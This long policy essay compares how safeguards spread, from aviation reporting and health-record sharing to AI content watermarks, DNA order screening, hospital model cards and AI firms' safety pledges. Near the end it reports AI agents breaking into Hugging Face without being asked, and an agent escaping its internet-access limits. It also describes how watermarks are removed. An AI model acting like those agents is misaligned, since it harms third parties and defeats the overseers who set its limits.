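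NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). NASA's *Supporting Statement* describes a similar scheme that it now runs for the railways. This is strong evidence that people will report their mistakes to a body they trust. It is weaker evidence that having NASA receive the reports instead of the FAA made the difference, because the FAA's scheme lasted less than a year and any new scheme needs time to become known.

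The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. AIN describes a separate scheme for charter airlines in which reports fell during the first half of 2025. The foundation behind it suggested the season, safer flying or better training as possible causes, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part. Immunity probably skews the reports too, since a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file one than a pilot who notices a badly lit taxiway. NASA's reports can therefore show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and no comparable country made those improvements without a reporting scheme.

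### How Estonia and Denmark built their records

Supporters of a single medical record for England, such as The King's Fund, often point to Estonia and Denmark. Neither country began by trying to replace the software in every hospital, which was the approach of England's National Programme for IT.

Denmark started in 1994 by setting up a public body, MedCom, to agree standard formats for sending prescriptions, referrals and laboratory results. It involved the GPs' organisation in the work. GPs got their test results faster and handled less paper, so they benefited before anyone asked them to open their records to others. A national website, sundhed.dk, followed in 2003. It mostly displays data that remain in hospitals' and laboratories' own systems, though each patient's medicines are kept in one central list.

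Estonia opened its national system at the end of 2008. The health ministry, large hospitals and the society of family doctors were among the founders of the organisation that built it. Hospitals and practices keep their detailed notes, but the law requires them to send standard documents, such as discharge summaries, to a national store. Estonia therefore mixes the two designs, although people sometimes describe it as leaving all its data at source. Patients in both countries can log in and see who has opened their records, and Estonians can also close documents to doctors.

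Early agreement with doctors and visible access logs would have addressed much of what English GPs and patients objected to. But Estonia and Denmark are also small. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and Denmark about 6 million, both fewer than London, and agreement is easier to reach when the heads of the main hospitals can all meet together. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Norway has slightly fewer people than Denmark, yet the doctors in Trondheim mostly used just one part of its national record.

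Timing may have mattered more. Denmark gave everyone a personal identity number in 1968, and Estonia had issued electronic identity cards for several years before its health records system opened. Estonia also had relatively little old hospital software to connect. Most GPs in England used computers by 1998, but they had competing products that could not exchange records. Denmark and Estonia both combined consultation, legal duties and good timing, so we cannot tell from their success which of these England lacked most.

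### Germany and Australia

Two larger countries have since tried to get the same result by changing defaults and imposing duties. In Germany, people once had to apply for an electronic record, and very few did. In 2025 the public health insurers created one for everyone who did not object. Since 1 October that year, practices and hospitals have had to add important findings, such as laboratory results, to these records.

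Australia went through the same steps more slowly. It launched a voluntary record in 2012, then gave people until January 2019 to opt out. According to the Australian Government's *Health Legislation Amendment (Modernising My Health Record—Sharing by Default) Bill 2024* (2024), an analysis of the proposed law, 90% of the population ended up with a record. But laboratories and clinics could still choose whether to add anything, and in 2024 they were sharing only about half of pathology reports and a third of scan and X-ray reports.

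| | Germany, autumn 2026 | Australia, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a record | About 73 million of 74.5 million in public insurance | 25.2 million |
| Patients' own use | 5.4 million have the digital identity they need to look | 7.9 million records viewed by patients |
| New documents a week | 3 million | Over 5 million pathology and imaging reports |

For each existing record, Australian providers add about five times as many documents a week as German providers. The comparison is rough because the documents differ, but the Australian total counts only test and scan reports. The German figures come from dpa-AFX's *E-Patientenakten füllen sich*, and the Australian figures come from the Australian Digital Health Agency (2026) and its press release issued a week after uploading became compulsory.

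Only about 7% of insured Germans can look at their own record. Sibylle Steiner of the KBV, which represents doctors in public insurance, told dpa-AFX that even people who want to use the app often fail to complete registration. In a survey for the drug industry body Pharma Deutschland's *Chronisch erfolglos*, 23.5% of respondents said they used the record. Many of them must have been mistaken or counted their doctor's use as their own.

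Doctors use the German record much more than patients do. They and other staff open more than 35 million medication lists a week, and 82,000 of 98,500 practices take part. The health ministry reports that 159,000 of 160,000 connected institutions have worked with the record, but this count doesn't distinguish those that use it daily from those that opened it once as a test. Bitkom's *Die elektronische Patientenakte wird 1 Jahr alt* (2026) claims that almost seven in ten practices use it intensively. Bitkom represents technology companies, so it has an interest in reporting high use.

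Germany's law has got doctors to use the electronic patient record, but many say it adds to their work. The KBV surveyed about 2,300 doctors and psychotherapists in the summer of 2026. Of the practices using the record, 72% found filling it in a heavy administrative burden, according to the news article *Elektronische Patientenakte*. Only about half were satisfied with basic functions such as uploading and displaying documents, and 53% had faults in the underlying network at least once a week.

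The Australian government had offered financial incentives and industry subsidies to encourage providers to share medical records, and uploads rose. But some large private providers said they would not share by default until the law required it, according to a parliamentary briefing quoted in *MyHR Expansion* (barnoldlaw, 2024). They had a financial reason to hold back. The government expects sharing to save $146.3 million over two years, largely by avoiding repeat tests, and much of that money would have gone to laboratories and clinics.

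Australia's *Health Legislation Amendment (Modernising My Health Record—Sharing by Default) Act 2025* makes providers' Medicare income for tests depend on sharing the results. If a provider does not upload a report within the set period, Medicare, the country's universal public insurance scheme, does not have to pay for the test. The patient still gets the rebate, and the provider has to return the money. A patient can ask the provider not to upload a result, and a doctor can withhold one because of a serious concern for the patient's safety. Providers that are not ready can apply for more time.

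Most of the known increase in sharing came before the duty began on 1 July 2026. The health minister said in a speech, quoted in FST's *Minister flags ‘sharing by default’ mandate for digital health record*, that the number of private radiology clinics connected to the system had more than doubled after he announced the plan in May 2023. By 7 June 2026, providers were uploading 105% more reports than at the time of the announcement, and patients were viewing 433% more, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Australians already seeing the benefits of sharing health information by default* (2026). Providers who had ignored incentives for years may have acted because they expected the law. But software was also improving, and Australia has no group of exempt providers for comparison.

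*Clinicians swarm My Health Record for clinical reports*, in The Medical Republic, says that clinicians' viewing of imaging reports rose by 866% between May 2023 and August 2026, and of pathology reports by 642%. Part of this rise is catching up from a very low starting point. Almost all GPs (99%) have used the record at some time, but only 45% of specialists have. In a poll of GPs described in Hoffman's *Upload test results to My Health Record, or else?*, 65% supported compulsory uploading, though almost half of those supporters wanted the government to make the record easier to use first.

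### Which remedy for which obstacle?

These cases involve five remedies, each of which removes a different obstacle and has fallen short somewhere.

| Remedy | Obstacle it removes | A case where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Refusing costs an organisation nothing | Automatic train brakes, which cost American railways about 20 times the expected safety benefit |
| Payment | Those who do the work gain little from it | The HITECH subsidies, which got hospitals to buy record systems but did less for sharing |
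| Trusted custodian | People fear what the recipient will do with their data | A Danish database of GP records |
| Visible audit | Patients cannot tell who has looked | Australia's access log, which few people open |
| Default setting | People never get round to acting | Do Not Track in Internet Explorer |

A legal duty is the most forceful of the five, so it can also compel people to adopt a product that is not ready. The duty works only if somebody can detect a breach. Australia's act allows officials to match Medicare claims against uploads, which should make missing reports easy to find. Germany's law also provides for penalties, but the health ministry told dpa-AFX that it had no figures on them.

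Payment seems to work best when it depends on the exact action it is meant to encourage. GPs in Greater Manchester gave far more inclisiran injections after the NHS changed how it paid them for giving the drug. By contrast, the HITECH subsidies depended only loosely on how many records a hospital shared.

A custodian can lose people's trust by going beyond what they agreed to. The Danish database was meant to improve treatment of a few chronic diseases. In 2014 Danes learned that it had been gathering diagnoses of every kind from GPs' records without legal authority. GPs protested, and the collection stopped. NASA can avoid this more easily, because it has no use for a pilot's name once it has understood the report. A health department that holds patients' records will always have other uses for them, so to keep patients' trust it would have to accept limits it could not remove on its own.

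In July 2026 about 33,000 Australians checked who had opened their medical record, or roughly one for every 760 records. A government that relies on patients to catch snooping is therefore relying on very few people. The log is still useful, because a nurse who is tempted to look up a neighbour can't know whether the neighbour checks it, and a hospital can check it too.

Defaults help only when the person who fails to act is causing the delay. Opt-out enrolment gave nearly every Australian a medical record, but laboratories left out half of their reports for reasons that had nothing to do with patients forgetting to enrol. Automatic renewal helped spread web encryption because sites stayed protected without their owners doing anything. A default can backfire when the signal is supposed to express a choice, as Microsoft found with Do Not Track.

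Australia removed the obstacle for patients in 2019 and the one for laboratories in 2026. Clinicians now complain that they cannot find what they need quickly enough during a consultation. The agency is requiring hospitals and other providers with older versions of one widely used viewing program to upgrade by late 2027. If specialists then open the record much more often, with no new duty or payment, awkward software had probably been keeping them away.

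## How far have AI safeguards that depend on other firms spread?

Australia could make laboratories share results because it was paying for the tests. AI companies rarely have that leverage over the firms their safeguards depend on. Labeling an AI-generated picture is useless if the social network showing it deletes the label. A chatbot that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses protects people less if DNA suppliers fill any order. A hospital can hardly judge a prediction tool if the developer won't describe it.

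### Labels for AI-generated content

There are two main ways to label AI-generated content. The first is a signed provenance record. Its main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a program generates an image, it creates a record containing the program's name and a hash, a number computed from the image's data. The company then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check that the signature is genuine and that the image hasn't changed since, because a changed image would give a different hash. But the record is stored alongside the image data in the file and is easy to remove.

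The second method, a statistical watermark, is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and usually has several reasonable choices. At each step, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

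If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. A text with 140 green tokens, or 70%, would arise by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same share would arise by chance about once in 17 texts, so the method cannot reliably identify a short message.

Neither label shows whether a picture is truthful, and a missing label doesn't show where it came from. People who run a freely available model on their own computers can turn off its watermark. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued that under plausible assumptions a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. Labels are therefore most useful for the many pictures whose makers don't try very hard to hide the source.

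Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a picture of her high street under water. OpenAI has attached signed records to its images since early 2024. She crops the picture in an editing program and posts it on a social network, where a stranger sees it.

| Step | Signed record | Watermark in the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Present if the company follows the standard | Present if the company uses one |
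| Editing program | Kept if the program supports the standard and signs an entry for the crop | Usually survives |
| Screenshot, if she takes one | Lost | Usually survives |
| Social network | Often deleted on upload | Usually survives, but the network needs the right detector |
| Viewer | Sees a label only if the network shows one | Sees a label only if the network shows one |

Social networks delete this kind of data because it takes up space and because a photo from a phone may include the location of someone's home. But a network could read the signed record before deleting it, then label the post.

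Independent tests suggest that most networks didn't consistently label AI-generated content. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested 516 posts that autumn and found that platforms had labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta missed some content from their own generators, so lacking another company's detector cannot fully explain the missing labels. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms may have improved since.

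Platforms that label AI images also get complaints. In 2024 Meta started putting "Made with AI" on pictures that carried the industry's signals of AI use. Photographers objected when the label appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the label into a menu for pictures edited with AI. Platforms have to handle the complaints about wrong labels, even though viewers get most of the benefit of correct ones.

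In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year but had not been released. The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective given enough text. In one survey for the company, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. In another, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not.

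OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that detection would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. These are fair objections, though a watermark that is easy to defeat can still catch the many students who would not bother to disguise their text.

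Two months later, Google made the opposite choice and released the code for SynthID, the text watermark it was already using in its Gemini chatbot. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues reported a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, so the watermark did not make the writing noticeably worse. The test did not measure whether users would leave once their teachers or employers could detect the watermark, which OpenAI's survey had asked about.

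The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the images, audio, video and text these produce so that machines can detect them. The duty began on 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market got a short extension. It should ease OpenAI's worry about losing users to a company that does not watermark, because rivals have the same duty. But this part of the Act does not require social networks to keep the mark or show it to anyone.

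California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, under an amendment passed the year before. Providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden label in pictures, video and sound, but not text, and offer a free tool to detect it. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to check for standard provenance data and tell users if they find it, and bans them from knowingly removing it.

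California's law places a duty on platforms, which is where the picture of the flooded high street loses its label. The main obstacle to labelling pictures has been that platforms gain little from showing labels, since they could already read signed records and mostly chose not to. If labels become common in 2027 with the same technology, that will support this explanation. Competition and technical weakness both hold back labels on text. A law that covers every chatbot deals with competition, but people will still be able to reword what a chatbot writes.

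### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. Companies that screen these orders use software to compare each one with lists of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If an order matches, a biologist checks what the sequence does, and other staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for ordering it. Most customers whose orders match are legitimate, such as laboratories that work on vaccines.

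Screening DNA orders is a safeguard older than modern chatbots, but it matters more if AI can help people design or plan something dangerous, because they would still need the physical material. The White House science office (OSTP) made this connection when it published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. DNA suppliers, not AI companies, run the screening and pay for it, while the public gets nearly all the benefit.

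Screening cannot reveal a customer's intentions, and its list of dangerous sequences is limited by current knowledge. It also flags harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones, and much of the cost comes from reviewing these false matches.

Suppose a DNA supplier fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each and makes $5 profit on each. Its screening software flags one order in a hundred, and each flagged order takes $100 of staff time. Screening then costs $100,000 a year, or $1 per order. If a rival does not screen, the supplier cannot easily raise its price, so it loses a fifth of its profit. Some customers may also leave because of the delays. If every supplier had to screen, they could all charge $101 and few customers would notice. But if the price of an order fell to $20, the same $1 would be 5% of the price, and a supplier that skipped screening would have a larger advantage.

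Many DNA suppliers screen orders anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have about 80% of the world market by the group's own estimate. That is much higher coverage than voluntary safeguards usually reach, perhaps because a supplier linked to an attack could be ruined. But it probably reduces the danger by less than 80%, since an attacker can still order from the other suppliers.

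#### The rules in 2026

The US government has changed its policy on nucleic acid screening several times. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards. It revised the guidance in 2023, and Biden's AI order then made screening a condition of federal research funding.

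The condition applied to buyers. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, institutions that received federal money for life sciences could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. This was clever because foreign suppliers that wanted those customers would also have to screen. A rule for American suppliers alone would have shifted business to foreign ones.

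On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Legis1 reports that they still had not done so by July 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

Even close observers disagree about what suppliers must do in the meantime. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that companies serving federally funded researchers must already screen under Trump's order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the same order as revoking the requirement and leaving the future of screening uncertain. Eurofins Genomics' customer notice, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, still describes the 2024 framework as a requirement and mentions stricter screening from October 2026, so at least one large supplier was preparing for the next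 stage of a policy that the government had said it would change.

A supplier that spends money to meet a rule loses out if the government drops the rule and its rivals never complied. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of this and asked Congress to put the funding condition into law so that a new administration could not simply reverse it.

Other governments have not gone much further. In October 2024 the UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of its Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes binding.

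Pressure to mandate screening has grown. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes an open letter of 3 June 2026 supported by life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would protect companies that already screen, because those that refused would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

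ARI also cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and it expects a similar result in the United States. That is a far better return than the American regulator expected from automatic train brakes, but the estimate is much less certain, because train crashes happen often enough to count, while the value of screening depends on the chance of an attack that may never have been tried. ARI also campaigns for a mandate. Still, screening would pay for itself even if the benefit were only a third of the estimate.

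Competition explains the remaining gaps in screening better than cost alone does. ARI notes that free, open-source software has made screening much cheaper, and companies with most of the market already do it. The remaining suppliers save money and may win customers by not screening, like the firms that do better without a filter when their neighbours have one. A mandate would remove that advantage. In the United States, the immediate obstacle is that the government has not replaced its own framework.

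### Documentation for prediction tools in hospitals

The patient-record software in American hospitals often includes tools that predict which patients will get worse. A sepsis alert, for example, warns staff when a patient's temperature, pulse, blood tests or other measurements resemble those of earlier patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse who sees the warning cannot tell from it whether the developer tested the tool on patients like hers.

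In late 2023, ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, finalised a rule called HTI-1 to make predictive tools easier to judge. From January 2025, a developer whose certified software offered such a tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, lists among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performed. People in the field call this set of information a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

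Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and publicly disclose how, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They did not have to offer predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the aim was to let users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and safe.

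The developer supplies the figures in a model card, so a card can overstate a tool's accuracy. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis tool on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. Epic's documents had reported 76–83%, but the researchers found 63%. The tool also missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A card with Epic's figures would not have revealed these problems, but it could have shown a hospital what Epic was claiming and where the claim came from, so that the hospital could check it against its own patients.

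Although certification is voluntary, the rule applied very widely. The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software. Model cards were therefore available by law almost everywhere within about a year of the final rule, but that doesn't show whether anyone read them.

#### Why the regulator removed the rule

ONC proposed to drop the requirement in December 2025, after it had been in force for less than a year. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the model cards and the duty to manage risks. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule also ends the duty to give sources for simpler tools based on medical evidence. ONC had first required such tools to show a source or citation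 in 2012, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms to be covered by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and by a federal rule against discrimination.

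The evidence for the first reason is thin. According to The National Law Review, it came from developers, who reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers pay for the cards and would like to stop, so they are not neutral. They are still probably right, because a nurse on a night shift has no time to read 31 facts about an alert.

On the second reason, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate that HTI-5 will save developers $108.1 million a year. That is worth about $1.55 billion today if the savings continue forever and later savings are discounted. But HTI-5 also removes 14 other certification requirements and changes several more, so the cards account for only part of the savings.

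ONC was also acting on presidential orders to cut regulation. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the proposal cited the White House's position on AI as well as the cards' lack of proven clinical value. ONC might therefore have wanted to drop the cards even if clinicians had read them. But after the public consultation, it kept 20 of the 34 requirements it had proposed to remove, including those on privacy and security.

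#### Who wanted the cards

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported much of it but asked ONC to leave the requirements for these tools as they were. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed their removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys and check their safety. Evidence that clinicians ignored the cards does not answer this objection.

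According to Legal 500, hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. ONC replied that hospitals were probably already paying for the removed features through the price of their software. But its analysis assumed that developers would spend their savings on new technology instead of lowering prices, in which case hospitals would pay the same and do more of the vetting.

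Whether the change saves money overall depends on how many hospitals want the information. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 preparing a card, and without it each hospital that wants the same facts spends $1,000 of staff time getting them. If 500 hospitals want them, they spend $500,000 to save the developer $50,000. If only 30 do, they spend $30,000, and the requirement was wasteful. We can't tell from the developers' reports about clinicians which case is closer to the truth.

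Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to require all 31 items. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer offers. Commenters also feared that developers would bring back removed features as paid extras. Hospitals cannot always rely on the FDA instead, because many of these tools fall outside its review of medical devices.

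Nonalgorithmic supports the case for oversight with figures from a six-state pilot in which Medicare uses AI to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests the AI had not approved. This is good evidence for checking what a tool does in practice. It is weaker evidence about model cards, since nobody found the problem by reading one and the tool was not part of a hospital's record software.

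The regulator's main argument was a lack of demand for the cards, but that applies only to clinicians. Hospitals wanted the cards, or at least their association did, while developers had to pay for them. The problem was therefore mostly that one group had to provide what another group wanted, as with Grudin's shared calendars. But asking for a free document in a public consultation is easier than bargaining for it. If hospitals start writing the 31 items into their contracts in 2027, that will show the demand was real. ONC has left open a return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, and those contracts would give it better evidence than the developers' reports did.

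## What decides whether AI companies use the safeguards they have?

An AI company can test its own model for longer, monitor what the model does or postpone a launch without the cooperation of a hospital or a social network. But choosing the safer version of a system means giving up some money, speed or capability, a loss that AI researchers call the alignment tax. For instance, a program that checks everything a model does costs money to run, and a filter against dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones.

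A safeguard that costs little to run can still be expensive for a company whose rivals don't use it. Suppose a developer expects its new model to be the best on the market for three months, and each month in the lead is worth $2 billion. Another six weeks of testing would cost $10 million in staff and computing, but it would also halve the lead, which would cost the developer $3 billion. If every rival also had to spend another six weeks testing, the lead would still last three months. The developer would start earning later, but would otherwise lose little more than the $10 million.

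AI companies have more reason to act than the network operators who let untraceable forged packets leave their networks, because a company may well be sued if its model does serious damage. Some safeguards might even pay for themselves, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions.

### Promises under pressure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them, and other companies soon published similar policies. Anthropic's policy sorted models into numbered safety levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model with level 3 protections without having fully defined level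 4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and had defined which capabilities would call for level 4. But it had also promised tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and the policy then in force did not include them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

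In the invented example, a long lead lets a developer pause without falling behind. Anthropic had promised to accept the disadvantages of safeguards, however large, but now it promised to do so only when it was far enough ahead. Its argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every developer makes the same argument about the others, nobody pauses.

Companies have a mixed record on other promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so some that scored zero may have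 protections they haven't made public.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is more telling, because its own agents caused the harm. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

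The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI widened its monitoring of agents only after that. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that by October OpenAI was testing monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents.

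This does not prove that OpenAI had been unwilling to pay for monitoring, since it had meant to isolate the agents and may have thought that was enough. But it evidently was not watching them closely, and there is no sign that it needed new technology to do so.

### Pauses at a price

OpenAI then made some expensive decisions. In August it stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably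 stayed within what it was authorised to do.

We do not know how much OpenAI lost through these decisions, but its rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

So AI companies will sometimes give up a lot to use a safeguard. However, OpenAI did so after a public attack by its own agents, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company, because releasing a model that exceeded its authority could have led to another attack, this time from a customer's computers. A company that slows down before anything has gone wrong gives better evidence of voluntary restraint.

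Anthropic is a possible example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

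Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. A single day's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but a large cost to the company should not have pleased its shareholders. The delay is also hard for outsiders to verify, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start.

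The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing new models after September, saying they meant to slow the pace rather than halt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month Amodei announced the delay. It then put further frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better.

METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR began the study before Amodei first called for a slower pace, so its figure mostly describes the speed that worried him, even though it looks bad beside his appeals.

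### What one company can do alone

That first appeal was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Amodei published in September. His two reasons for slowing down were the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and so speed up their own development. He proposed three steps, only one of which Anthropic could take by itself.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
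|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company | METR at work in Anthropic; a narrower pilot at OpenAI |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Rival companies, with government support | A White House accord on controls and audits, but no limit on pace |
| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | Governments | US steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

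Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The companies therefore need help from governments that have shown little interest in slowing down. President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

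Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how cautious it is willing to be on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could wait that long voluntarily, but it would lose up to 11 more weeks to any rival that did not. We would expect this gap if most of the burden of waiting comes from doing it alone, though Anthropic may also just be starting with a short trial.

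Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public, but may not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's account of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

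Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Amodei would count this as an example of what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, competition for staff can offset part of the alignment tax. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

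OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The pilots are short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's staff may talk to freely, and none of the assessors can read its internal messages, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR, which produced the story, that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

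Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, even though it praises the choice of assessors and welcomes OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily.

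The companies have been more reluctant to give up control of information than to spend money. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Yet Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Markus's theory would predict this. The divisional accountants she studied lost the chance to explain their figures before head office saw them, and an AI company loses the same chance when an evaluator has free access.

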